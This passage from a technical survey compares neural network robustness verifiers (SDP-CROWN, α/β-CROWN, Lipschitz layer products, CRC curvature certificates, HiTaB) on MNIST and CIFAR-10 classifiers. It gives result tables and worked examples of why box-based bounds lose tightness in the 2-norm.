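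The largest CIFAR-10 network had 2.47 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 74%. The table shows results at a 2-norm radius of 8/255, about 0.03.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s per image |
| GCP-CROWN | 6.0% | 286 s per image |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s per image |
| Layer product | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |
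| Attack ceiling | 72.5% | |

The simplest Lipschitz bound proved about eight times as many images robust as the best of the older verifiers did. SDP-CROWN proved 32 more of the 200 images robust than the layer product did and left 18 undecided. It took about four hours, and at that speed the full test set of 10,000 images would take more than eight days on the same graphics card. Computing the layer product takes 1.2 seconds and only has to be done once, regardless of the number of images.

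The other eight networks were smaller or classified MNIST digits. The LipSDP column gives the best result from any variant that finished, and a dash means none finished.

| Network | Radius | Ceiling | GCP-CROWN | Layer product | LipSDP | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54.0% | 41.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 19.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.5% |
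| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | – | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 20.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 3.0% | 33.0% | – | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47.0% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 18.0% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 31.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 46.0% |

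LipSDP took between one minute and almost two hours per network to compute these constants, and it improved on the layer product by at most two percentage points. A tighter global constant therefore helps little on these networks. SDP-CROWN gains more because it bounds the network over the ball around each image.

On the fully connected network, which has only 200 hidden units, two older verifiers did better than SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% of images robust, taking 2.5 seconds per image, while GCP-CROWN proved 41% in about three minutes per image. BM-Full, a full semidefinite relaxation, proved 53%, close to the ceiling of 54%, but it needed about 18 minutes per image and the other eight networks were too large for it. A linear-programming verifier proved only 9%, even using the tightest range it could establish for every unit. Most of what it lacked must therefore be information about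 how the units' values depend on each other.

### Why a box loses so much

Bound propagation describes the possible inputs to a layer by a separate range for each unit, which amounts to a box. The following classifier shows how much this can lose in the 2-norm. Let the logit difference be

$$g(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i),$$

and take the input $x = 0$, where the margin is 1. The most damaging perturbation of length $\rho$ spreads evenly over the coordinates. Each one rises by $\rho/10$ and the sum by $10\rho$, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.1.

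Within the ball, each $x_i$ lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, and the tightest line above the ReLU on that range is $\frac{1}{2}x_i + \frac{1}{2}\rho$. Summing the hundred lines gives an upper bound of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i + 50\rho$. Since $\sum_i x_i$ is at most $10\rho$ in the ball, bound propagation bounds the fall at $55\rho$ and certifies a radius of only 0.018.

The excess comes from the constant $50\rho$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \frac{1}{2}v + \frac{1}{2}|v|$, this constant must bound half the sum of the $|x_i|$. That sum reaches $100\rho$ at a corner of the box, where every coordinate has changed by $\rho$, but the corner is $10\rho$ from the centre. Inside the ball the sum cannot exceed $10\rho$, so a constant of $5\rho$ is enough, which gives the exact certificate, 0.1. The layer product also gives 0.1 here.

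With $n$ units, the box has corners $\sqrt{n}$ times as far away as the edge of the ball. For balls centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues express the loss with a simple formula. Let $s$ be the vector of the negative slopes in the linear bound, here a hundred entries of $-\frac{1}{2}$. The constant term of the lower bound is

$$-\rho\,\|s\|_1 \;\text{ for the box}, \qquad -\rho\,\|s\|_2 \;\text{ for the ball}.$$

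The 1-norm of a vector is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times its 2-norm. In the example, the 1-norm is 50 and the 2-norm is 5. Chiu and colleagues prove that the ball's constant is the best possible for the given slopes in a single ReLU layer centred at zero.

SDP-CROWN applies this idea at every hidden layer. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and recomputes the constant term for a ball that contains all possible inputs to the layer. For balls centred elsewhere, the constant depends on a multiplier that the program optimizes. This adds one number per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite relaxation of a layer with $n$ units needs about $n^2$.

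### The effect of training for a small Lipschitz constant

All nine networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Chiu and colleagues first trained each one normally, then trained a fresh copy to imitate its outputs while penalizing the spectral norms of the weights. They did this to obtain networks with enough 2-norm robustness for a meaningful comparison. However, this training also favours the layer product, because it penalizes the spectral norms that this bound uses. For normally trained networks, the Lipschitz certificates in the earlier MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons proved no robustness at the tested radii.

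Small norms help SDP-CROWN too. It computes the radius of the ball at each hidden layer from the product of the spectral norms of the preceding layers, so large norms make the balls too large to be useful. The test therefore shows that Lipschitz bounds can beat general verifiers on networks trained for Lipschitz certification, but it provides little evidence about other networks.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with networks trained without this regularization. A weight matrix maps a ball to an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Suppose a layer maps a circle to a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-axes of 10 and 0.1. SDP-CROWN then encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius 10, which is 100 times too wide in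 the thin direction. In general, this factor equals the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of the suitably scaled weight matrix, and ordinary training does nothing to keep this ratio small.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted shape as a constraint and optimizes the slopes of the linear bounds, which the earlier version took from the box. Enforcing the full semidefinite condition would take too much computation, so the method uses a simpler sufficient condition that suits graphics cards. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best existing methods, and by 27 to 63.5 points when combined with branch and bound. The earlier verifiers had therefore missed much of the 2-norm robustness of networks trained without Lipschitz regularization.

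### Corners in piecewise linear networks

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, attributes part of this gap to activation functions such as ReLU and MaxMin, which make the network piecewise linear.

When a decision boundary has a corner, the points at distance $\varepsilon$ from it form a rounded surface. A certificate with a global Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a radius of $\varepsilon$ at the points where the logit difference equals $\varepsilon L$. In a piecewise linear network, those points form a surface made of flat pieces, which cannot match the rounded one.

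Suppose the logit difference is $g(x) = \max(x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The rival class wins where all coordinates are negative, which is a corner with its tip at the origin. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ in the 2-norm is exactly 1, so the certified radius at the point where every coordinate is 0.8 is 0.8. But the nearest boundary point is the origin, at a distance of $0.8\sqrt{d}$, which is 1.13 in two dimensions and 8 in a hundred.

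Outside the rival's region, the function

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(x_i, 0)^2}$$

has the same decision boundary and the same Lipschitz constant, and its value is the true distance. Certificates based on this function are exact. Leino proves a general version of this. Every decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce also has an implementation for which the Lipschitz certificate identifies exactly the robust points. Piecewise linear networks do not have this property.

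The loss grows quickly with dimension in Leino's thought experiment, which uses a cube of side $\varepsilon$ that lies outside the rival's region and touches the tip. The certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ fails throughout the cube, although only points within $\varepsilon$ of the tip are vulnerable. These points make up 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten.

A piecewise linear network can approximate the rounded surface with many small flat pieces, but that uses capacity it could otherwise use to classify. Leino therefore recommends developing smooth activation functions. The possible loss of accuracy depends on how often images lie opposite a sharp corner, which cannot be determined from the thought experiment. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks avoid this limitation, but their running time can grow exponentially.

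### CRC against CROWN on smooth networks

For smooth networks, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* compares CRC with a version of CROWN bound propagation that accepts general activation functions. The table shows mean 2-norm certificates for 150 correctly classified MNIST images. The networks use sigmoid activations and have 1,024 units per hidden layer. Both methods compute certificates against only the runner-up class.

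| Hidden layers | Training | CROWN | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 1 | Curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, CRC's certificates are 1.7 times larger than CROWN's with one hidden layer and about 43 times smaller with three. The curvature bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, whereas CROWN uses the range each unit can reach around each image. Adversarial training does not help CRC in deep networks either. After training against projected gradient descent, the mean certificate for the network with three hidden layers was 0.254 with CROWN and 0.007 with CRC.

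With the penalty, CRC's certificates are about 2.6 times as large as CROWN's at every depth. As in the test of SDP-CROWN, training minimized a quantity that only one of the methods uses, in this case CRC's curvature bound. But CROWN's mean certificate also doubled in the network with three hidden layers, so the penalty did more than tighten CRC's own formula.

CROWN was also at a disadvantage because it encloses 2-norm balls in boxes, which may account for part of CRC's lead. The experiment dates from 2020, before α-CROWN, and doesn't show how CRC would compare with a current verifier designed for the 2-norm. The original SDP-CROWN can't provide that comparison because its semidefinite bound is specific to ReLU.

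Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack is another way to measure tightness. The table lists both at a radius of 0.5 for networks trained with CRT, Singla and Feizi's full method.

| Hidden layers | Certified by CRC | Under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 96.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 94.7% | 1.2% |

These gaps are much smaller than SDP-CROWN's on most of its networks. But the comparison favors CRC, because CRC's certified figures cover only the runner-up class.

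Both methods ran on ordinary processors. With one hidden layer, each took about 0.2 seconds per image. With three hidden layers, CRC took about 0.8 seconds and CROWN took between 4 and 6. Singla and Feizi warn against comparing these times directly, because their CRC program processed images in batches and the CROWN program processed them one at a time.

### How often CRC finds the exact distance

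CRC found a point on the decision boundary, and therefore the exact distance to the boundary, for 44.17% of the MNIST test images on a network with one hidden layer, 22.59% with two hidden layers and 19.53% with three.

Those figures depend on strong curvature penalties, with weights of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Without a penalty, the rates were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%, the last being one image out of 10,000. The penalties reduced clean accuracy by 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points.

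Exact here means exact for the runner-up class. The overall distance is shorter if another class is closer.

A certificate that is not exact can still be close. In networks trained with the same penalty weights, CRC found the exact distance for fewer than half of the images, but only about 1% of images were undecided at a radius of 0.5.

Singla and Feizi point out that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and see their results as evidence for smooth activations with bounded curvature. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases and CRC is exact only when its condition holds. ReLU networks also have easy cases, as Croce and colleagues showed on traffic signs with their linear-region formula.

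### The maximum norm

In the maximum norm, the set of perturbations is a box, so a separate range for each coordinate describes it exactly at the input. In the example with a hundred ReLU units, bound propagation allows a fall of $50\rho + 50\rho = 100\rho$. Raising every coordinate by $\rho$ produces exactly this fall, so the certificate of 0.01 equals the true distance.

Chiu and colleagues cite a proof by Salman and colleagues that the lines used in bound propagation are essentially the best possible for a box when each unit is treated separately. They also report that many of the highest-ranked entries in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, use bound propagation because it scales to large networks under box perturbations. Bound propagation can still lose information in hidden layers, because a weight matrix usually turns a box into a tilted shape. Branch and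 bound recovers much of this information when the radius is small and few units are unstable.

The mixed-integer verifier that Croce and colleagues used likewise did much better in the maximum norm than in the 2-norm.

Lipschitz certificates compare less well with verification in the maximum norm, because converting a 2-norm certificate to that norm divides its radius by $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. To guarantee a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, a 2-norm certificate has to reach 111/255. The 1-Lipschitz network with a smooth head and 21 convolutional layers certified 38.1% of the images at 108/255, slightly less than the required radius. Croce and colleagues had certified 45.8% at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255 with a network trained for that norm. Because the figures come from different networks, they give only a rough indication of how much the conversion weakens the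 certificate.

Computing a layer product directly in the maximum norm avoids the conversion but loosens the bound in another way. Each layer's constant is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For the random layer of 1,024 units above, this constant is more than 25, compared with a spectral norm of about 2, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

### Curvature bounds inside a complete verifier

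A verifier for smooth networks can divide the set of inputs into smaller and smaller boxes, since smooth units have no "on" and "off" cases to split. HiTaB, by Entesari and Fazlyab, does this until the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance. For each box, it takes the smallest of three upper bounds on the output, which use limits on the slope, the curvature and the rate of change of the Hessian.

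Derivatives help because they make the error shrink faster as the boxes get smaller. The error is proportional to the width of the box with a slope limit, and to the square of the width with the exact gradient and a curvature limit. In six dimensions, lowering the error a thousandfold with a uniform grid would take $1000^6 = 10^{18}$ boxes using the slope limit and about $32^6 \approx 10^9$ using the gradient and curvature limit. HiTaB splits only where necessary, so it needs far fewer than either.

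In the quadrotor experiment described earlier, the controller had six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh units. Adding the Hessian reduced the number of boxes 7.6-fold at the looser tolerance but only 3.7-fold at the stricter one. The stricter tolerance requires smaller boxes, where Entesari and Fazlyab expect the greatest benefit, so this trend is the opposite of what they expect. One possible reason is that HiTaB maximizes the gradient and Hessian terms separately, which leaves an error that shrinks only with the square of the box width.

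Wei and colleagues describe the extra computation per box in a similar scheme as slight, but in HiTaB's runs each box took about 2.6 times as long at the looser tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the stricter one. Entesari and Fazlyab compared their verifier only with a closely related method that uses curvature bounds, not with GenBaB, which extends CROWN-style branch and bound to smooth networks.

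HiTaB's bounds also deteriorate as the number of inputs grows, because it computes its constants in the 2-norm and converts them. For a box with half-width $\varepsilon$ and $n$ inputs, the increase in the output is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\lambda\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\,n^{3/2}\,T\varepsilon^3,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strongest upward curvature at the centre (zero if there is none) and $T$ limits how fast the Hessian changes. The factor $n^{3/2}$ is about 15 for the quadrotor and 21,952 for an MNIST image. Cutting every side of the box in half once gives 64 boxes for the quadrotor and about $10^{236}$ for the image, so this kind of search suits small controllers much better than image classifiers.
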